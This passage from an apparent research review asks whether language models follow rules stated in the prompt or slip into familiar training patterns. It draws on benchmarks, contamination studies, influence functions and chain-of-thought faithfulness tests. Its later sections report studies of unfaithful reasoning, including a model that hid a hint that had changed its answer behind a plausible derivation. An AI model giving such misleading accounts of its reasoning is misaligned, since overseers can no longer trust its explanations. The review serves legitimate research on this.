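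The researchers conclude that the name alone makes no difference, because no model's scores on XOR and ZENT differed significantly at depth 5. But all five models scored at least 96% on both at that depth, which leaves little room for a difference. The scores at other depths tell against the claim:

| Model | Depth | XOR | ZENT | p (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2 | 98% | 74% | 0.001 |
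| QwQ-32B | 3 | 100% | 82% | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 100% | 88% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 62% | 82% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 100% | 82% | 0.003 |

These p-values come from applying the researchers' own test to their published scores. With five models and five depths in the main comparison, one or two results near 0.05 could easily occur by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a result as extreme as QwQ's at depth 2. Claude's result was repeated in a second set of problems at depth 7, where the model again scored 100% on XOR and only 80% on ZENT.

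So the name can matter, but its effect depends on the model and the depth, and GPT-4o did worse with the familiar name. The researchers didn't record the length of QwQ's answers, so we can't tell whether it skipped steps too. QwQ's errors probably didn't come from answers being cut off at the token limit, because it got every ZENT problem right at depths 4 and 5, where its answers should have been longer.

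A loss of accuracy on ZENT is not leakage, because nothing misled QwQ. The model only lost the help of something familiar, as with the respelled Welsh puzzles.

### Errors that look like AND

The strongest sign of leakage in this test comes from Claude Sonnet 4 at depth 2. It got 14 of the 50 DREM problems wrong, and every wrong answer was the one AND would have given. The researchers take this as evidence that models substitute a particular familiar operator for an unfamiliar one.

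Claude's overall score of 72% understates the pattern. At depth 2, AND and DREM give different answers only when exactly one of the three inputs is true, as in the worked example above. That is 3 of the 8 possible cases, or about 19 problems out of 50. Claude therefore gave AND's answer to roughly three quarters of the problems where the two operators differ.

Still, there are only two possible answers, so an error can match AND for other reasons. In all 14 errors, Claude answered "False" when the correct answer was "True", which could reflect a bias toward "False". Claude could also have misread the last row of the table, the only row where AND and DREM differ.

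A general preference for "False" should also have caused errors on TARN and ZENT, but Claude made none on either operator at depth 2. TARN, like DREM, turns two falses into True. ZENT is XOR and DREM is its opposite, so applying DREM twice cancels the reversals, and ZENT and DREM chains at depth 2 have the same answer for every set of inputs. The errors were therefore specific to DREM. Confusion with AND is a plausible explanation, though the test can't show that the confusion came from training text.

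The researchers also report that at depths 3 to 5 the errors on DREM began to match XOR instead. At depths 3 and 5 every wrong answer must match XOR, whatever caused it, because a DREM chain with an odd number of steps always gives the opposite of the XOR chain. At depth 4 the two chains always agree, so no wrong answer can match XOR. Operators with more than two possible outputs would avoid this problem, because different familiar rules could then predict different wrong answers.

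### Correct steps, wrong answer

At depth 7, Claude made 31 errors of a different kind, in which it wrote out all seven steps correctly, arrived at "True", and then answered "False". In the second set of problems it did this 34 times out of 300. When the researchers showed the original 31 solutions to Claude in new conversations and asked what the last step had computed, it answered correctly every time. GPT-4o answered correctly for 30 of them.

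Leakage from an operator's familiar meaning doesn't explain these errors well. Eight of the 31 were on IF-THEN, which has its usual name and rule, and the written steps show that Claude had applied the table correctly. A test that scored only the final answers would count all 31 as failures to follow the rule.

The researchers call the errors structural because they occurred in about 6% of answers at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Chance still affected which problems Claude got wrong, since only 46% of the original errors recurred when the researchers repeated the test at temperature 0. Claude made none of these errors in 300 problems when a prompt made it fill in the result of each table lookup. The errors were common at depth 7 but not at depth 8. The researchers suggest this is because Claude becomes more careful with longer chains, but they didn't test this.

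### Randomly generated grammars

Truth tables are small and appear in every logic textbook. To get rules that no model can have seen, one can generate them at random. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, did this with context-free grammars, which are lists of replacement rules. Here is a small one:

S → P Q, P → R R, Q → R V, R → t5, V → t8

One starts from S and replaces each capital letter until only symbols beginning with "t" are left. This grammar can produce "t5 t5 t5 t8" but not "t5 t8 t5 t5". The model receives a grammar and a string and has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string.

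The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. In spring 2025, o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4%, and the full GPT-4.1 only 53.9%. Most of the eight models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules.

The amount of work grows quickly in this task. Standard algorithms take a number of steps proportional to

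*G* × ℓ³

where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The models' chains of thought grew at first but then became shorter as the strings got longer, after peaking at around a tenth of the permitted length. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models as either a full derivation or a guess, and the share of guesses rose with the length of the string. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of 62 test cases, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

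Some errors were slips in an otherwise sound derivation, and others came from relying on irrelevant clues, such as the length of the string. One small model rejected a string because it didn't contain t27, a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The string was invalid for other reasons, so the benchmark counted the answer as right.

Models failed this test more often as the problems became more complex. Accuracy fell from high to no better than chance as the problems grew larger, even though they were all about equally unfamiliar, with new grammars and neutral symbols. Unfamiliarity could still lower the scores overall, but measuring that would require familiar grammars of the same size, which the benchmark doesn't include. The researchers point out that models may know the standard methods for such problems from training, so success would show that they can apply a known method to new rules.

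*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) varied how familiar the word order was. The study generated pairs of artificial languages and asked models to translate from one to the other using a grammar that covered both. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, and its accuracy fell as either grew. The target language's word order made no real difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, as in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. If GPT-5 had been relying on the grammar of familiar languages, this order should have been harder.

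GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew, although the grammatical rules were the same. It sometimes invented words or switched to another script. With Hebrew vowel marks it scored 0% even on the shortest sentences, perhaps partly because only exact matches counted and a computer can store the same marked letter in more than one way. The other results suggest that unfamiliar characters are hard to copy and write, regardless of what they mean.

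### Unseen automaton problems

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that unfamiliarity causes failure. The task is to design a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if the last state it reaches is marked as accepting. For example, a machine that accepts strings ending in "a" needs two states, one for when the last letter was "a" and one for when it wasn't.

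The researchers collected 90 problems from textbooks and websites and created 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of these by hand, combining several conditions or telling a story about, say, a chess opening. For the other 120, they generated random machines and converted each into a formula for the strings it accepts. The conversion uses Arden's theorem: if *R* = *Q* + *RP* and *P* doesn't include the empty string, then *R* = *QP*\*. Here the plus sign means "or" and the star means any number of repetitions. For a starting state that the machine returns to after every "b", the equation is *R* = ε + *Rb*, where ε is the empty string, so *R* = *b*\*, which means any number of b's.

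| Model | Published problems | New problems | Novelty gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 63.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 55.7 |

All three models also answered every question about the theory of automata correctly. Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models succeed on published problems mainly through memorisation. (The percentages don't quite fit the stated numbers of problems. None of the three scores in the first column, for instance, is possible with 90 problems marked once each, so the researchers may have left some out.)

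The gap doesn't support this conclusion, because the new problems are also harder. The researchers rate 139 of the 180 as medium or hard, and a hard generated problem typically needs at least 13 states. The published problems include standard exercises such as "ends with ab", which needs three. The study has no set of new problems that matches the published ones in difficulty, so it can't separate the effects of novelty and difficulty.

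All the problems were equally new, but the models had more trouble correcting their mistakes on the harder ones, which points towards complexity as the cause. The researchers gave them up to three hints, starting with strings that the machine had handled wrongly and ending with the exact location of the error. With all the hints, the models corrected every easy problem they had got wrong, but failed to correct 20% to 38% of the medium ones and 39% to 54% of the hard ones.

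Some errors do resemble leakage. For the formula *a*\*(*a*+*b*)(*a*+*b*)\**a*, one model built a machine for strings ending in "a". Building that machine is a standard textbook exercise, and the answer is almost right, but the formula also requires at least one letter before the final "a". Counting how often models produce the machine for the nearest textbook problem would show whether they were reverting to familiar exercises, as counting base-10 answers does for arithmetic. Other errors don't fit this explanation. For example, a model would correctly describe the language as strings ending in "ab" and then build a machine for strings ending in "ba".

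The study also reports that step-by-step reasoning made all three models worse, but the researchers told the models to think "internally" and forbade any written steps, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a written chain of thought. When the researchers instead asked for four standard construction methods, Gemini's score rose from 29.3% to 54.0%. Much of its initial failure therefore didn't reflect a lasting inability to solve new problems.

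### Varying familiarity and complexity together

Complexity can't explain every failure. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on languages from very simple random automata, and the models did worse than basic statistical programs. But the prompts gave examples instead of rules, so the models had to work out each rule before they could apply it.

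A better way to compare the two causes is to change both in one experiment. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or which rule it would break. They used the usual symbols, then exchanged the meanings of pairs such as plus and minus, and finally replaced the operators and keywords with new symbols, each a single token. These are the results for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model, with one of the two sets of rules they tried:

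| Programs | Median length | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated by a model | 106 lines | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Randomly generated | 786 lines | 89% | 58% | 68% |

In short programs, using new symbols lowered the model's accuracy by one point, while exchanging the meanings of familiar symbols lowered it by 22. Since the programs were equally complex, the difference suggests leakage. One program in six contains a division by zero, which looks harmless after the exchange because it is written with a multiplication sign. A model that read the sign in the usual way would accept all these programs and lose about 17 points. Consistent with this, Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell after the exchange, and that this model's most common error on short programs was to accept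 an invalid one.

In the longest programs, new symbols lowered scores by 21 points instead of one. Unfamiliarity can evidently matter much more in a long problem than in a short one, perhaps because the model has to look up the new symbols many more times. But the programs also differ in style, so length may not be the only reason.

Models also don't always do better with new symbols than with exchanged meanings. Across all the models, the median loss on short programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with exchanged meanings. The two conditions aren't equally demanding, because the new symbols also replace words such as "while" and "break", which the exchange leaves unchanged. Weaker models may lose more from having to look up every symbol than from a few misleading ones.

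## Tracing answers to the training data

In every test so far, researchers change the prompt and infer from the model's errors what it learned in training. If a model gives base-10 answers to base-9 sums, it has probably seen a lot of base-10 arithmetic, but the answers don't identify the text responsible. A high Leak-Rate doesn't identify it either. To look for that text, researchers need the training data, and the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish theirs. Much of the work therefore uses a few open models, especially the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series, whose training data is public.

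### Searching for the same words

The most direct method is to look up a model's output in its training text. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the array lists all suffixes in alphabetical order. All suffixes that begin with "he likes yellow" are therefore next to each other, and counting them gives the number of times the phrase occurs.

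*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace whole answers. For each position in an answer, it looks up the text from there to the end. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, but the index is in alphabetical order, so an entry next to where the text would fall shares the longest opening with it. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match. *OLMoTrace* then drops matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made of the least common tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

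In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The program found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. OLMo may have recalled that line, but it would probably have written the same line if it had done the calculation, because the notation is standard. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

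Even an exact copy of a test question in the training data may have little effect on a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in data from the last training stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. (The developers have since fixed this.) The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. If it had memorised the answers to all the copied puzzles, it would have scored about 50% or more.

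The lack of a match also does not show that an answer is new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. For the same reason, an exact search would probably miss the original of an obfuscated puzzle.

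### The same problem in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates by comparing meanings instead of strings. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, selected the items closest to each test question, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge which were duplicates. When they compared its judgments with their own labels, Gemini had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of the less exact duplicates. They found duplicates for 76% of the programming problems in the harder of their two sets, but the true share is probably higher because Gemini missed some duplicates and the search skipped 99% of the pretraining data.

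Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for shared strings. The researchers tried seven such filters and similar tools on the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5%. Together they removed 10.9% of the duplicates for the harder programming set and 0.6% for the easier one. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after filtering, including discussions of a question, fragments of its solution and synthetic data.

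The easier set consists of problems such as writing a function that flattens a nested list. Many programming courses include this exercise, and unsurprisingly, every problem in the set has a duplicate. For such basic tasks, it is hard to distinguish contamination from ordinary learning.

The researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact copies or rewritten versions. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. On ZebraLogic, however, training on rewritten puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it by almost 9 points.

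Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they extend to other questions in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence for this is weak. The related benchmark for the murder mysteries was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, against about 24% for guessing, so a broader improvement could hardly have shown up in the score. In programming, the gains did carry over, raising the score on a related benchmark from 55% to 67%. The training items also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and solutions from a better model produced larger gains, so Olmo 3 may have learned a useful method as well as the content of the test.

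The more realistic experiment, which produced the gains of 10 to 11 points, added duplicates of each question at roughly their natural rate. But it did this for 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the data and the model got a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the uncontaminated model getting worse with further training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% on the questions without duplicates.

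### Counting what occurs together

A learned association may come from thousands of documents, none of which resembles the question. In an early study of this, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) compared a model's accuracy with how often the terms in a question occur in its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) cites that study among several that found that models' reasoning depends on how often similar problems appear in training. But frequency is hard to separate from difficulty. Small numbers, for example, are both more common than large ones and easier to multiply.

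Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, count pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. From these they estimate how strongly the training data links the two:

*P*(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both / occurrences of the question phrase

If "the Eiffel Tower" occurred 1,000 times and 600 documents contained both it and "Paris", the estimate would be 0.6. Wang and colleagues then compare these estimates with the probabilities the model gives the same answer phrases, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists rank the phrases in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They call this correlation distributional memorisation.

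The researchers applied the method to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, and not significant for translation. Larger models did better on every task, but the correlation grew with model size only for trivia. The researchers conclude that recalling facts depends on memorisation, while harder reasoning depends on generalisation.

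This fits the idea that applying rules is different from recall, but the evidence on reasoning is weak. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the school maths problems used to test reasoning, so the researchers had to score how closely the written steps resembled a reference solution. A low correlation in a model that can't do the task doesn't show that it generalises. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because true statements tend to be common, and a model that has learned the truth will also give them a high probability.

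Another version of the measure, also used in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), looks only at neighbouring words. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what comes next. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, the probability of a token is

*P*(token) = count(run followed by token) / count(run)

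If the longest run were "my koala eats", which occurred 40 times, and "eucalyptus" followed it 30 of those times, the probability of "eucalyptus" would be 0.75. This measure misses links between distant parts of a text, so Wang and colleagues count pairs.

### Scoring each token of a chain of thought

A single wrong token can ruin a long solution, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, apply such counts to individual tokens. At each point in a chain of thought, their method, STIM, takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely. It correlates their probabilities with three kinds of frequency in the training text:

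- local: how often each token follows the words immediately before it
- mid-range: how often it occurs with influential words from the model's own answer so far
- long-range: how often it occurs with influential words from the prompt

The highest of the three correlations identifies the dominant source. In one example, OLMo 2 13B was asked to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". For the token "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. Li and colleagues attribute the error to how often "appearing 5" occurs in the training text.

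They compared ordinary tasks with rarer versions, which used, for example, binary numbers, decimals or less common fruits. The last two columns show how often the local source was dominant among the wrong tokens:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, rarer | Local source, ordinary | Local source, rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | 67.3% | 47.4% |
| Formulas | 89.8% | 39.3% | 51.7% | 44.3% |
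| Counting | 43.1% | 19.2% | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Capitalising titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |

The researchers conclude that memorised local patterns cause most of the errors. The table doesn't establish this, because STIM assigns a dominant source to every token, even when all three scores are low. With 20 pairs of unrelated values, a rank correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the highest of three independent ones would average about 0.2 by chance. Any fluent text should also show some correlation. For example, after "appearing", a number is more likely than a verb both in the training text and in a competent model's predictions, but this doesn't explain why the model chose 5 over the right number.

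Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on the ordinary tasks but lower scores on the rarer versions, so a high score isn't in itself a sign of error. Li and colleagues suggest that models rely on memorized material that doesn't fit when a problem is unfamiliar. That would be leakage in the broad sense, but the rarer versions are often also harder, with longer numbers and lists.

STIM has some value for finding mistakes. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. Automatic tools chose the faulty steps and the wrong tokens, so the labels contain some errors. The counts may also be inexact, because Li and colleagues searched a corpus called Dolma 1.7, whereas Liu and colleagues list a different one, olmo-mix-1124, as the pretraining data of an OLMo 2 model.

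### Estimating the effect of a document

Matches and correlations don't show whether a document affected a model's answers. The direct test is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but doing this for every document is impossible. Retraining even small models takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU hours to check which sentences had taught models some rules of grammar.

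Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use the loss, a number that is high when a model finds a text improbable, and its gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would alter the loss fastest. If *g* stands for a gradient, the influence of a document on an answer is

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

Without *H*⁻¹, the formula would multiply the two gradients number by number and add the products. The sum is positive if changing the weights to make the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving a weight would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, so one document can move that weight less.

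Suppose a model had only two weights, with *g*(answer) = (2, 4) and *g*(document) = (1, 3). Suppose also that *H* had curvatures of 1 and 4. Dividing the document's gradient by the curvatures gives (1, 0.75), so the influence is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 5. For billions of weights, researchers can only approximate *H*.

Ruis and colleagues used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

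For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though the collection contained answers to some of the steps. The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve such problems. For all 20 slope questions with the larger model, the top 100 included a document that explained the calculation in code or mathematics, such as a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

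A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the pattern to the formatting of the steps, but they conclude that the models learn general procedures from documents instead of retrieving answers.

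The missing answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, and a fact like 3 × 7 = 21 appears in many. Removing one would change almost nothing, even if the model recalled the answer. The shared influence between questions with different numbers is harder to explain by recall, since remembering the slope for one pair of points doesn't help with another pair. However, the study covers only 2.5 billion tokens and leaves out the later training on example answers. It also used familiar problems that the models usually got right, so it doesn't show what happens when a rule in the prompt conflicts with a learned procedure.

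Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. For the questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

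In the largest models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for words like "himself", even though an ordinary keyword search found those perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A sentence with a high influence score may therefore be related to an answer without being where the model learned it.

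The experiment also showed that removing a fact's apparent sources from the training data often doesn't stop a model from getting it right. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts. After the researchers removed the sentences that named both things in a fact, and many that named only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of those facts right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also pick the right answer from partial clues, such as which answers are common for that kind of question.

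### Training a model on known data

Researchers who train a model from scratch on data they made know exactly what it was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this with strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

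The models were always right on combinations they had trained on. Models trained on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2 and then tested on applying F1 twice got the intermediate string right every time, but the answer right only 0.01% of the time. Applying F1 twice to APPL should give APPL. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models copied the most similar procedure from their training, F1–F2, which gives CCYN. Leakage tests are designed to detect this kind of specific error, and here the researchers know where it came from.

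The 0.01% seems to be coincidence. For a string such as ANAN, F1 and F2 both give NANA, so the wrong operation produces the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

A correct answer can also hide a failure. Models trained only on F1–F2 got every answer right when asked for F2–F1, but every intermediate string was wrong. They had applied the operations in the order they were trained on, and the order doesn't affect the final string. The models got no answers right when tested with an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter.

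Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. Some of their tests can't support this. In one, models trained only on F2 had to apply F1, and they got everything wrong. But the prompts don't define the operations, so neither a model nor a person who had never seen F1 could know what it does. The fair test uses a new combination of known operations, but the training included only three combinations, which gives a model little reason to learn each operation separately. The models quickly learned the new combination with a small amount of further training, in which about 1.5 examples in 10,000 used it.

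Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ

*B* is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different the test problems are from the training problems. If none of the test problems occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the formula is consistent with a model solving every new problem or none.

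Models this small, trained only on letter strings, may not represent large ones trained on most kinds of human writing. However, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two existing models further on the letter strings. On new combinations, Qwen3 14B got 0.01% right and Llama 3 8B got 8.5%.

These results make size alone a less likely explanation, but they don't fully answer the objection. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, and they too had to learn the operations from examples of a few combinations. In the Novel Operator Test, where the prompt defines each operator, o3-mini made almost no errors. Applying a stated rule is a different task from working out what F1 means from training examples, so a model's failure to infer a rule is weak evidence that it can't apply one.

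Experiments that control the natural-language text models are trained on give mixed results on whether the models generalise. Sindlinger and colleagues describe one by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Their models still learned the construction, with the help of related ones that remained. In another, Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text. The models learned that a word goes with "herself" from sentences where it came directly before "loves herself", but not from sentences with "helping the child" in between.

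## Evidence from written reasoning and from inside the model

Some of the letter-string models that Zhao and colleagues trained reached the right answer through wrong steps, which a test of the answers alone would have missed. To study how a model produces an answer, researchers can edit the steps it writes and see whether the answer changes, or they can edit the numbers the network computes along the way.

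### Deleting written steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had 16 models think step by step about short reviews, school maths problems and up to four other kinds of question. They split each chain of thought into sentences, then gave the model the question again with one sentence missing. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also gave the model the question with just one of the sentences. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer on their own. The combined score is

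score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a model writes six steps. Removing either of two steps changes the answer, and one step alone is enough to recover it. The score is 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.28. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
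| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" if it improves accuracy and its single steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but its single steps don't matter, and "decorative" if neither is true. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning. The exceptions, in their view, are models trained on reasoning problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good solutions.

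The contrast between model types is less clear than that. The researchers inferred from the results of Grok-4's reasoning mode that it had no such training, but in its 2025 announcements of Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI says it trained their reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning. The mode's low scores therefore count against the researchers' explanation. The DeepSeek models in the study are distilled versions, existing models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions without reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Ultra, which the researchers put in the group without such training, scored 0.79 on maths, close to o4-mini's 0.86.

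### Are the steps really decorative?

In these tests the model can still see the question. GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about why the review "very, very slow" is negative. Deleting one leaves the other four and the review itself, so a changed answer would be surprising. Claude's necessity was 35% on reviews that the researchers wrote with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, compared with 3% on reviews with a single cue.

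Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing one step disrupts at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes to classify a review, which is absurd. But their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because the answer survives if a deletion breaks either one.

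The label "genuine" has problems too. Given a review and one of its own sentences about the review, o4-mini returned to its original answer only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would have done so about half the time. Most likely, many of its replies were empty or unreadable and the scoring program counted them as changed answers. Kimi K2.5's scores may have the same problem. With three different prompts that asked for the answer alone, it got 0% of the reviews right, although guessing would get about half right. The researchers caught one such error. After they corrected the program that read Claude's answers to a news-sorting task, Claude's necessity score fell from 73% to 3.5%.

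A comparison with human judgments casts more doubt on the method. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined 633 chains of thought from two small open models. Human annotators had labelled each chain as either faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning produced the answer, or unfaithful. A step-deletion score measures the average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed, and it should be higher for faithful chains. When a faithful chain was randomly paired with an unfaithful one, the faithful chain had the higher score only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

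Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one justifying a ready-made answer depends more on the text. The annotators couldn't see inside the models, so their labels may be wrong. But the score was also the opposite of what was expected on chains that didn't depend on such labels. In these, a hint had changed the model's answer, and the model had written a plausible derivation without mentioning the hint.

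The same thing could easily happen with invented notation. To solve *brin ka tol*, a model might write "*tol* means 7". The solution needs that fact, but if someone deletes the sentence, the model can look *tol* up in the prompt again. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes steps that an argument needs from steps that affect the model's behaviour. A step can therefore have a low necessity score even when the model is applying the rules carefully. Changing the step to "*tol* means 6" would be more informative than deleting it. If the model then answers 10 in the notation, it is using the written step, and if it still answers 11, it has either corrected the error or ignored the step.

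Models can ignore their own written steps. In the Novel Operator Test, Claude wrote seven correct steps and then gave the wrong answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) produced such behaviour deliberately by training small models on arithmetic with errors in the example solutions. Once the errors passed a certain rate, altering a model's written steps barely changed its answers. During training, models first worked step by step, then went through a mixed phase, and finally skipped steps.

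### Copying values from one run into another

Researchers have to look at a model's internal values to find out what it does with a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Attention heads move information between token positions, and they often work together. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice and others suppress it, which leaves "Mary" as the next word.

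Activation patching shows which components of a model affect its output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Because patching changes the model's internal values, it can identify causes, whereas STIM's correlations can't establish that a frequent phrase caused an error.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it to look for abstract variables. Their main task was to continue a pattern of random tokens. In the pattern ABA the first token returns at the end, and in ABB the second one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these right after two examples. For the patching experiment, the researchers paired prompts like these:

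| Pattern | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

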